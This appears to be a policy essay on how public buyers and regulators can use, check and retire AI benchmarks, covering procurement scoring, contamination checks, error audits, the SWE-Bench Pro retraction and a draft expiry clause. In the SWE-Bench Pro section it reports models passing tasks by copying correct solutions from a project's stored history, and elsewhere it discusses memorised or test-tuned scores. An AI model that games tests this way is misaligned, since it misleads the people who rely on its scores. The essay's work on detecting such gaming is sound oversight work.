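Whether luck matters depends on which of the two measures in NIST AI 800-3 the council needs: accuracy on the fixed set of questions, or generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of questions. If both assistants give the same answers every time, A is certainly better on these 400 questions. But the council is buying answers to next year's questions, and for those the 400 are only a sample. In AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. *New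 Report*, NIST's summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

The council can learn more from the same test in two ways. First, because both assistants answered the same questions, it can compare them on the ones where only one was right. If A alone was right on 16 questions and B alone on 4, A's lead of 12 is unlikely to be chance. If the split was 58 to 46, the same lead could easily be chance. Second, the council can ask each question several times to see how consistent the answers are. Keller and colleagues use a statistical model to separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. If an assistant always fails on questions about lodgers, the council can send those to a benefits officer, but it can't do that if the assistant fails on different questions each day.

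A pass band avoids paying for noise. The council gives 20 accuracy points to every bid from 80% up to 90%, and 40 points to any bid at 90% or above:

| | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86% | 83% |
| Price | €110,000 | €100,000 |
| Price points | 54.5 | 60 |
| Accuracy points, straight line | 12 | 6 |
| Total, straight line | **66.5** | 66 |
| Accuracy points, pass band | 20 | 20 |
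| Total, pass band | 74.5 | **80** |

B now wins, and neither firm would have gained anything by tuning its product from 83% to 86%. Small differences still matter at the edge of a band, where a bidder with 89.75% gets 20 points fewer than one with 90%. The council could put fresh questions to any bidder within 3 percentage points of an edge, provided it announces this in the tender.

A band also hides real differences. If residents ask 10,000 questions a year, a true gap of 3 points means 300 more wrong answers. A council that cares about those errors should pay for a bigger test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap that size, it would need about 2,300 questions, or fewer if the two assistants tend to fail on the same ones.

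### Public support awarded partly on benchmarks

South Korea has awarded public support partly on benchmark scores, in a development contest rather than a purchase. The Ministry of Science and ICT gives selected teams access to computing power and other help to develop national foundation models, which are large general models that other firms can build products on. In January 2026 it cut the number of teams from five to three, using a score out of 100. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' assessments for 25. Of the 40 benchmark points, 20 were for international benchmarks common to all teams, 10 for a national agency's test and 10 for benchmarks particular to each team.

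LG AI Research came first, with 33.6 points for benchmarks, 31.6 from the experts and the full 25 from the users. SK Telecom and Upstage also advanced. Naver Cloud scored high enough to advance, but the ministry excluded it because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen and so wasn't independent enough. NC AI scored too low to advance.

The council could borrow the mixture of benchmarks, expert evaluation and user evaluation, because a team that tuned its model to the benchmarks still had to satisfy experts and users. The 10 points for team-specific benchmarks are harder to defend, since two teams can get the same mark on different tests. Naver Cloud's exclusion also suggests that a buyer should make any condition it considers essential a separate requirement, because a high total score can hide a failure to meet it.

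### Testing the bidders

US federal agencies already have instructions to test the AI they buy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, issued them in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-22. It strongly encourages agencies to write performance-based requirements. Agencies must also test proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one, but the memorandum names no benchmark. It doesn't cover national security systems or common commercial software with some AI inside, such as an ordinary word processor.

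M-25-22 is most specific about monitoring after the award. An agency that runs an independent evaluation must use data it defined itself, keep those data from the vendor, and match them as closely as possible to what the system will handle in use. The vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs for the evaluation. An agency may let the vendor run the tests, but must then watch the testing closely and get results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The council could apply the same rules to bidders. It should test the whole product, including its filters and the documents it searches, and hide from the markers which bidder's product gave each answer.

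The council also needs to decide who marks the answers. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023) discusses an earlier US draft policy that barred a system's developers from reviewing it. He would also exclude the system's future users, since wanting the system could bias their review. The council can hardly do without its benefits department, which knows the rules best, but it could ask a neighbouring town's officers to mark some of the answers.

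A later memorandum, M-26-04, relies more on vendors' own results. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, carries out an executive order that requires language models bought by the government to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which often includes benchmark scores
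- resources for users
- a way for users to report bad answers.

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for the vendor's bias evaluations and its benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy. The memorandum does not specify which benchmarks, so the vendor can choose the ones that suit it. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

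This is a reporting duty on the scale of reliance, but an agency can strengthen it. If the agency includes suitable evaluation factors in its solicitation, it may use the disclosures to compare offers, which would turn a vendor's chosen benchmark into an award criterion. Agencies should also identify relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. The Department of Energy (2026) has issued mandatory procurement policy to apply M-26-04 across the department. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

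### Acceptance and later updates

Once the winner has installed its assistant, the council should test it again on new questions before paying. The contract should require the original minimum of 80% on this test, not the accuracy stated in the bid. Even if A's true accuracy is exactly 86%, it would score below that on new questions almost half the time. The winner of a close contest is also more likely than the loser to have had a lucky first test. A product with a true accuracy of 83% would still score below 80% on 400 questions about one time in twenty, so the contract could allow one repeat with fresh questions.

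The supplier will then replace the underlying model, perhaps several times a year. M-25-22 encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the supplier deploys it, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one fails. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many federal agencies, has since written a contract clause for language models. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies to GSA's new solicitations. It covers products that have a language model as a material feature and that take in or output government data.

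The clause leaves the choice of tests to the government. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use at any time. The contractor must report within seven calendar days any material change that makes the model more biased, less safe or less accurate. This gives an agency more freedom than a fixed benchmark would, but leaves the contractor with little idea of what it must pass. A fair contract would at least describe the property being tested and the pass mark.

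Seven days' notice may also come too late, because a bad update could answer hundreds of residents in that time. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the clause that provided access to the old and new models at the same time. The council should ask for this so that it can put the same questions to both versions before residents see the new one. It should allow a margin for chance when comparing them, or it will reject many updates that are as good as the versions they replace.

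A firm that resells another company's model may not be able to keep such promises. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that contractors remain responsible for models they don't control and may depend on the developer to tell them about changes. The council can run a small set of questions every week to detect unreported changes.

The test will also need new questions. Under Article 72 of the EU directive, a major change to a contract normally requires a new competition, unless the original tender provided for the change in a clear and precise clause. The tender should therefore state that the test will have new questions each year.

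### Whether public buyers can carry this out

All this assumes a buyer that can write good questions, judge the answers and refuse a product that fails. Sanchez-Graells doubts that public buyers can. He criticises the UK's policy of what he calls "regulation by contract", which relies on buyers to impose good behaviour through contract terms. The policy presumes that the buyer is in the stronger position and sets the rules, but he argues that neither is necessarily true for AI. The buyer has to control both the technology firm and its own colleagues who want to use the product. The buyer also relies on industry-led standards, while the supplier has more say over the contract's performance measures and controls the self-assessments that follow. He proposes an independent authority instead.

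The history of the GSA clause supports part of this argument, since even a buyer as large as the US government gave way on several points between March and September 2026. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares the versions. The March draft banned AI components from outside the United States, but GSA dropped the ban in June after strong criticism from industry. The June draft required models to be truthful and politically neutral, while the final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity.

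Some of those changes were improvements. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, called the neutrality requirement technically and contractually unworkable. GSA also kept the terms that matter most for evaluation. It can still test the model and stop using it, contractors must supply their testing methods on request, and the clause overrides their commercial terms. A large buyer can evidently keep the right to test, but a town council with a €100,000 contract has far less bargaining power.

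Shared services could make up some of the difference. In August 2025, GSA opened USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try models from several developers. A national body could offer councils a similar service, with a checked grader, secure access to the products and staff who can interpret the results. NIST's new blind-testing programme has some of this in place, though not yet for tasks like the council's. Councils could also buy together, which would give a supplier more to lose by refusing a test.

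The councils could write the questions themselves. If writing and checking one takes half an hour, 400 questions take 200 hours, which is a lot for one town. If fifty councils each wrote 40, each would spend 20 hours and they would share a bank of 2,000. Each purchase could then use a different random sample, plus a few questions about local rules. The central body should not give every council the same fixed test, because suppliers would then optimise for it.

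Councils that use a shared service still need an independent authority, because a council under pressure to cut costs may accept a weak product and residents take no part in the negotiation. The authority could set a minimum standard for every public-facing assistant and check complaints after launch. The council would remain responsible for choosing a product that can answer its residents' questions.

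## Detecting a worn-out test and replacing it

A body that runs one test for fifty councils, or for a whole market, has to notice when the test stops working. Saturation is easy to see, but a test can fail while scores are still well below the maximum, as SWE-bench Verified did. An authority can also compare scores on old and fresh prompts, look for scores that cluster at the pass mark, compare scores with harm in the field, and re-mark a sample of answers.

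### A gap between old prompts and fresh ones

Suppose a ministry's rule cites a refusal test whose 1,000 prompts have been public for two years. The authority commissions 1,000 fresh prompts, written to the same instructions, and puts both sets to a chatbot. It answers 2% of the old prompts unsafely and 5% of the fresh ones. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0082, or 0.82 percentage points

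The 3-point gap is therefore about 3.7 standard errors. If the chatbot were equally safe on both kinds of prompt, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 4,000 tries. With only 200 prompts in each set, the same percentages would give a gap of 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be luck.

The calculation shows that the chatbot does worse on the fresh set, but not why. The old prompts may have been in its training data, the developer may have tuned it to their style, or the fresh prompts may be harder. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a safety filter that caught 91.0% of harmful public prompts and 33.8% of new ones. The new prompts also disguised their purpose better, so the cause of that drop is also unclear.

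The cause matters little when judging the product, because the chatbot exceeds a 2% limit if the fresh prompts fairly represent real requests. But the authority needs to know the cause to decide what to do about the test. It has to remove leaked prompts, use different writers if developers have learned the current style, and equate the scores if the fresh prompts are harder.

### Separating leaks, tuning and harder prompts

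The authority can check whether the fresh prompts are harder by running both sets on the older models it keeps for equating, which cannot have seen either. It can then subtract any difference in difficulty from the gap between a newer model's scores on the two sets. In *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a small open model to memorise 200 public science questions. Before the training, the model scored 62.5% on those questions and 53% on 100 fresh ones, a gap of about 10 points that memorisation cannot explain. Afterwards it scored 100% and 74%, beating the much stronger GPT-4o mini on the public questions (84.5%) but not on the fresh ones (81%). The gap had grown to 26 points, so memorisation accounts for about 16 of them.

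Suppose a reference model in the ministry's case gives 4% unsafe answers on the old prompts and 5% on the fresh ones. Harder prompts then account for 1 point of the chatbot's 3-point gap, leaving 2 unexplained. But the reference model's results have their own margin of error, and the remaining 2 points equal only 1.6 standard errors. With a dozen reference models whose errors were independent, they would equal about 2.3 standard errors.

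Two further sets of prompts help to separate a leak from tuning. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) recommends changes that leave the property measured intact, such as new names, altered numbers and irrelevant extra clauses. The tester fixes the changes before scoring and reports both results with intervals. In the request for tablets to put in a father's tea, the father could become an aunt and the tea a bowl of soup. The authority could also commission new scenarios in the old style and others based on real conversations. In an idealised case, with difficulty already subtracted, the rates of unsafe answers would look like this:

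| Prompts | Chatbot memorised the prompts | Developer tuned it to the style |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompts | 2% | 2% |
| The same prompts with details changed | 5% | 2% |
| New scenarios in the old style | 5% | 2% |
| New scenarios from real conversations | 5% | 5% |

Real results will be messier, since a developer may do both and a model may still recognise a prompt after small changes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives an example of the second row. On 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper attributes the drops to overfitting, but the comparison includes no model known to be free of it, so some of the 13.3- and 15.8-point drops could be because the altered tasks are harder.

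The paper's evidence of leaks is much stronger. Its researchers gave four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last of the four. The lower figure is pessimistic, because the model might have solved some of those problems anyway.

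To use this method, an authority would need access to the base model, which providers seldom release. Failure to reproduce a prompt also proves little, because the researchers counted only complete matches.

A small gap does not prove that a test still works either. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately trained some versions of a family of French and English models on benchmark data. Scores also rose on some tests excluded from that data, by up to 17 points on a medical one. Training on one test can therefore raise scores on fresh items too, in which case the gap understates how much the developer has trained for tests. A gap will also fail to appear if both sets of items come from the same published source. If the test's writers adapted all 2,000 prompts from one public guide to poisons, a model trained on the guide would have an advantage on every prompt, including those nobody had seen.

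### Clusters, incidents and the answer key

If the pass mark is 90%, the authority can count the models that score just above it and just below. If scores are spread smoothly, the two counts should be similar. Suppose 14 models score between 90% and 91%, and 3 between 89% and 90%. If each of the 17 were equally likely to fall on either side, 14 or more would land above the pass mark less than 1% of the time.

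Such a cluster suggests that providers are working towards the pass mark, which they can do honestly by improving a model's safety until it passes and then stopping. But they may also retest models that narrowly failed until one passes, or never submit the failures. The authority can tell these cases apart only if providers must register every run. A cluster therefore justifies running the gap check but not withdrawing the test.

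The authority checks scores against incidents to see whether better scores mean less harm. Suppose the average rate of unsafe answers falls from 8% to 2% in two years, while serious complaints stay at 30 per million conversations. If the test covered the behaviour behind those complaints, they should have fallen to about 8 per million. The authority has to use a rate because the number of complaints will grow with the number of users. A new reporting channel can also increase complaints when nothing has become more dangerous. The Commission, for example, recently launched a complaints tool for alleged breaches of the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times.

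This check is weak when the harms are rare. A fall from 12 serious incidents one year to 9 the next could easily be due to chance. Where privacy rules allow, the authority would get a steadier figure by marking a random sample of real conversations each year with the same instructions.

Errors in the answer key are the easiest to find. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of MMLU, the general-knowledge test, that found errors in 6.49% of all its questions and in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. If all the errors in the full test were wrong answers in the key, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 93.5%. A higher score would then be a warning, because the model must have given some of the key's wrong answers.

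A refusal test relies on marks given to each answer rather than an answer key. To check those marks, the authority can ask two people who have not seen them to re-mark 200 answers. If they overturn 12, the estimated error rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%. The sample has to be random, because checking only the prompts that strong models fail finds errors faster but overstates how common they are.

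### Seven grounds for withdrawing a benchmark

Someone then has to decide, based on these checks, what to do with the test. San Joaquin and colleagues propose seven criteria for deprecating a benchmark and suggest which problems call for repair and which for withdrawal. Repair, which they call partial deprecation, keeps the sound items and removes or corrects the rest.

| Criterion | What it could mean for a refusal test | Suggested response |
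|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Every new model refuses nearly every prompt | None specified |
| Contamination | Models have memorised the prompts | Usually repair |
| Statistical bias | 95% of the prompts are dangerous, so a model that refuses everything does well | Usually repair |
| High annotation error rate | The grader's marks are often wrong | Repair or withdrawal, depending on the extent |
| Task obsolescence | The prompts concern a danger that no longer exists | Usually withdrawal |
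| Invalidated assumptions | The test asks single questions, but users now hold long conversations | Usually withdrawal |
| Semantic drift | New slang has changed what some requests mean | None specified |

San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds. They want their criteria to work like case law, with past decisions guiding later ones. This approach suits a research community better than a regulator, since a provider will ask why a 6% error rate ended one test but not another. The list of criteria also omits tuning to a test's style, the problem a legal citation is most likely to cause, although they say the list is not exhaustive.

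Their procedure has three phases:

1. Assessment. The benchmark's developers or an outside authority review it regularly, using score trends, published criticism and feedback from users.
2. Reporting. Whoever makes the decision publishes the reasons, the evidence, a timetable, any alternative test and advice on how to read past results.
3. Notification. The notice appears where the benchmark first appeared, much like the retraction of a scientific paper, and important users hear directly.

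An authority can act without the benchmark's developers, who may have run out of money or stopped answering. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a safety institute urgently withdraws a university's test of whether AI systems help people make controlled chemicals, and tells the university afterwards. The university appeals, the institute asks it to cover newer compounds and use more data sources, and the improved version becomes the recommended replacement.

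The appeals process must offer at least a contact person, a deadline for a decision and the chance to propose repairing the test instead of withdrawing it. San Joaquin and colleagues also want a review board of independent experts. A drafter should also give researchers who find serious faults in a cited test the right to challenge it and get a decision within a fixed time.

The paper proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a list of deprecated benchmarks for safety-critical capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. The Office would inspect published scores, test models itself, consult experts and then notify national authorities. Providers of models on the EU market would have to correct their model cards by a deadline the Office sets. The 60-member Scientific Panel could serve as the review board, though the paper doesn't suggest this.

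The legal basis for a deprecation list is weaker than the paper implies. It cites Article 15(2), which only asks the Commission to encourage benchmarks, and Article 51(3), which covers classifying general-purpose models. A list issued today would probably be guidance. San Joaquin and colleagues also suggest blocking access to models that were tested on deprecated benchmarks. It would be fairer to disregard the old result and ask for one from a better test, since the provider may have run the old test before it was deprecated.

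### The retraction of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark that OpenAI recommended on 23 February 2026, shows how benchmarks lose their standing when no such procedure exists. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Anthropic's model Claude. The audit found that many of the tests barely checked the intended feature. One required a wrong answer because it treated 3 as belonging to a list that contained only 5, 3.14159 and 4. A reader later audited the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable and told the benchmark's maintainers, who did not reply.

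Other organisations relied on the test in the meantime. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, used it for its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says that staff checked their set-up by reproducing OpenAI's result for GPT-5.4. This can confirm that two organisations run a test the same way, but both will get the same misleading score if the tasks are faulty.

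In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its coding index. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied the correct solution from a project's stored history. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, more than four months after the LessWrong post.

In OpenAI's audit, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed the flagged tasks, and five software engineers reviewed them separately. Their counts of 200 and 249 broken tasks led to the estimate of about 30%. The faults were of four kinds: tests that rejected valid solutions, instructions that left out requirements, tests that accepted incomplete solutions, and misleading instructions.

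The figures also cast doubt on the best scores. The top model scored 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests explain up to 30 of these. To pass the others, the model must have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, or found the answer somewhere.

OpenAI carried out this audit itself and had a commercial interest in the result. Its coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The outside audits had already found serious faults in SWE-Bench Pro, but the 30% figure is OpenAI's own. It covers only the public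 tasks, not all 1,865 listed by Scale AI, which developed the test.

Judged against the three phases, OpenAI's retraction did fairly well on reasons and evidence. But the company named no successor, gave little advice on how to read old scores and offered the test's developers no appeal. It had no duty to do these things, because any company may publish its opinion of a test. An authority whose rule cited SWE-Bench Pro would have needed to do all three, and to decide whether to trust an audit by a firm it regulates.

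Even a careful procedure can recommend a poor successor. In a partly fictional sample report, San Joaquin and colleagues withdraw parts of the original SWE-bench, effective November 2025, and direct users to SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned three months after that date. A rule that keeps an old test in force until a good replacement exists could keep it for years.

### Four legal ways to change a test

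If the EU named benchmarks under Article 51(3), the Commission could change the list by delegated act, using the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 97*. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. The act takes effect only if neither objects within three months. Either can extend this period by another three months, and it ends early if both say they will not object. They can also revoke the Commission's power at any time.

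If the Commission had adopted an act naming SWE-Bench Pro on the day OpenAI recommended it, the act would have taken effect in late May without an extension. With an extension, it would have taken effect in late August, after OpenAI had withdrawn the recommendation. Removing the test would then have required a second act with its own waiting period.

Politics can take much longer than the formal procedure. According to Bertuzzi (2025), the Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 on an update to the compute threshold, and France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own firms. The threshold was still the same in July 2026. Capture, where regulated firms steer the rule, is hard to recognise because a government can have both a good argument and a national company to protect.

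An agency that keeps its list of tests outside the text of the law can remove one in days. The law would then require providers to use "a test on the authority's current list", or the list would serve as guidance. This weakens outside control, because no parliament reviews each change and a small agency staff may depend on experts who work for the companies it supervises. Published reasons, declarations of interest and appeals reduce that risk.

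Revising a standard is probably the slowest way to replace a worn-out test. Because the standards were late, the Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act (in a Council of the EU document) tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that the final amendment moved the start of those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. A committee that struggles to finish the first edition of a standard is unlikely to replace a failed benchmark within months, and large firms can more easily pay staff to attend its meetings.

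An expiry date needs no decision at all once it is in the rule.

| Means | Speed of removal | Accountability | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Usually three to six months after adoption, plus drafting | Parliament or Council can block it | Governments protect national firms |
| Agency-kept list | Days or weeks | Reasons, appeals and courts | Firms influence staff and expert panels |
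| Expiry date | Automatic, but only on the date | The lawmaker sets it in advance | Firms lobby for extensions or delay a successor |
| Standards revision | Often years | Committee procedure and Commission approval | Well-funded firms dominate the drafting |

A drafter could combine these in a delegated act that names a test, gives it an expiry date, and lets the agency suspend it sooner. Adding a test would then get political review, but the agency could remove one quickly. This is safer than the reverse, provided the provider's underlying duty continues after the test expires or is suspended.

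### The change from one test to the next

During an overlap period, both tests are in use. Letting providers pass either one is the simplest rule, but it lowers the standard. A weak model with a 30% chance of passing each test has a 51% chance of passing at least one, if the results are independent. It would be better to require results from both tests for six months while counting only the old one, unless the old test has already failed. This gives the authority scores from the same models on both tests, which it needs to set the new pass mark.

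It also has to decide what happens to models approved under the old test. Mondaq reports that the amended AI Act covers high-risk systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. This spares providers from rebuilding products that were lawful at launch. If the same rule applied when a worn-out test was replaced, a weak model could stay in service as long as it had no significant design changes, and providers would have a reason to put off improvements that might count as significant.

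A short screening test offers a compromise. In the earlier example, 15 of 40 approved models would fail a better test, but nobody knows which. The authority could give each model 200 fresh prompts and flag any with eight or more unsafe answers. This would catch about four in five models whose true rate of unsafe answers is 5%, and wrongly flag about one in twenty of those whose rate is 2%. Marking all 8,000 answers would take 400 hours at three minutes each. Models that pass the screening could keep their approval for a year, and the rest would take the full test at once. In either case, the public register should give the name and version of the test each model passed.

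Who pays for re-testing affects when a test is replaced. If providers pay whenever a test changes, they will resist replacing bad ones. If the authority pays from a fixed budget, it will be tempted to wait. If the organisation that maintains the test earns a fee for each run, it profits from declaring old editions worn out. A levy on all approved models avoids most of these problems. Suppose a full re-test costs €20,000 per provider and happens every two years. Forty providers could each pay €10,000 a year into a fund, with lower rates for small firms, and would gain nothing by delaying a change. A provider that changed its product or trained it on the test should pay for its own re-test.

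### A model expiry clause

The proposal to amend the AI Act contained a precedent for combining a trigger, a date and a fallback. A Commission decision that standards and guidance were ready would have started the high-risk rules. According to a document from the Council of the EU, if no decision came by 2 June 2027, fixed dates would apply instead, beginning six months later. The amendment as adopted simply set those dates. A clause for a named benchmark can use the same three parts to end a test instead of starting a duty:

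1. Date. Version 1 of benchmark X shall cease to count as evidence of compliance 24 months after this rule takes effect. The authority may extend this period once, by up to 12 months, after it has published the results of the checks in paragraph 2.
2. Trigger. The authority shall suspend the test within 30 days if it finds any of the following:
   - a gap of at least 2 percentage points between the public prompts and equivalent fresh ones, after adjustment for difficulty, that is statistically significant at the 95% level
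   - errors in more than 5% of a random sample of at least 400 marked answers
   - withdrawal of the test by its maintainer, or loss of a component needed to run it.
3. Evidence from others. Any person may submit evidence of such a fault. The authority shall publish a reasoned reply within 60 days.
4. Fallback. If the test expires or is under suspension and no successor is in force, the provider shall show that unsafe answers are below 2%, with 95% confidence, on unseen prompts that an independent body selects. The duty to keep unsafe answers below that limit continues throughout.
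5. Successor. The authority shall propose a successor at least nine months before the expiry date. For the last six months, providers shall report results on both tests.
6. Past approvals. An approval based on the old test shall remain valid for 12 months after expiry or suspension, or until the provider significantly changes the product, whichever comes first. The authority may require a screening test at any time and end the approval of a product that fails the full test that follows.
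7. Appeal. A provider or the test's maintainer may appeal to an independent panel within 30 days. The suspension shall stay in force during the appeal.

The numbers are starting points. In the worked example, a remaining gap of 2 points would trigger suspension with a dozen reference models but not with only one, so how well the clause works depends partly on the authority's budget for reference models.

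The fallback matters most because it determines who gains from delay. If the old test stayed in force until a successor was ready, firms that did well on it would have a reason to obstruct the successor. If the duty lapsed, every provider would have a reason to obstruct the successor, and one that disliked the old test could get rid of it by leaking the prompts. Under paragraph 4, a provider that sabotages the test faces unseen prompts and the same 2% limit. The independent body must have those prompts ready in advance, which means paying for a reserve it may never use.
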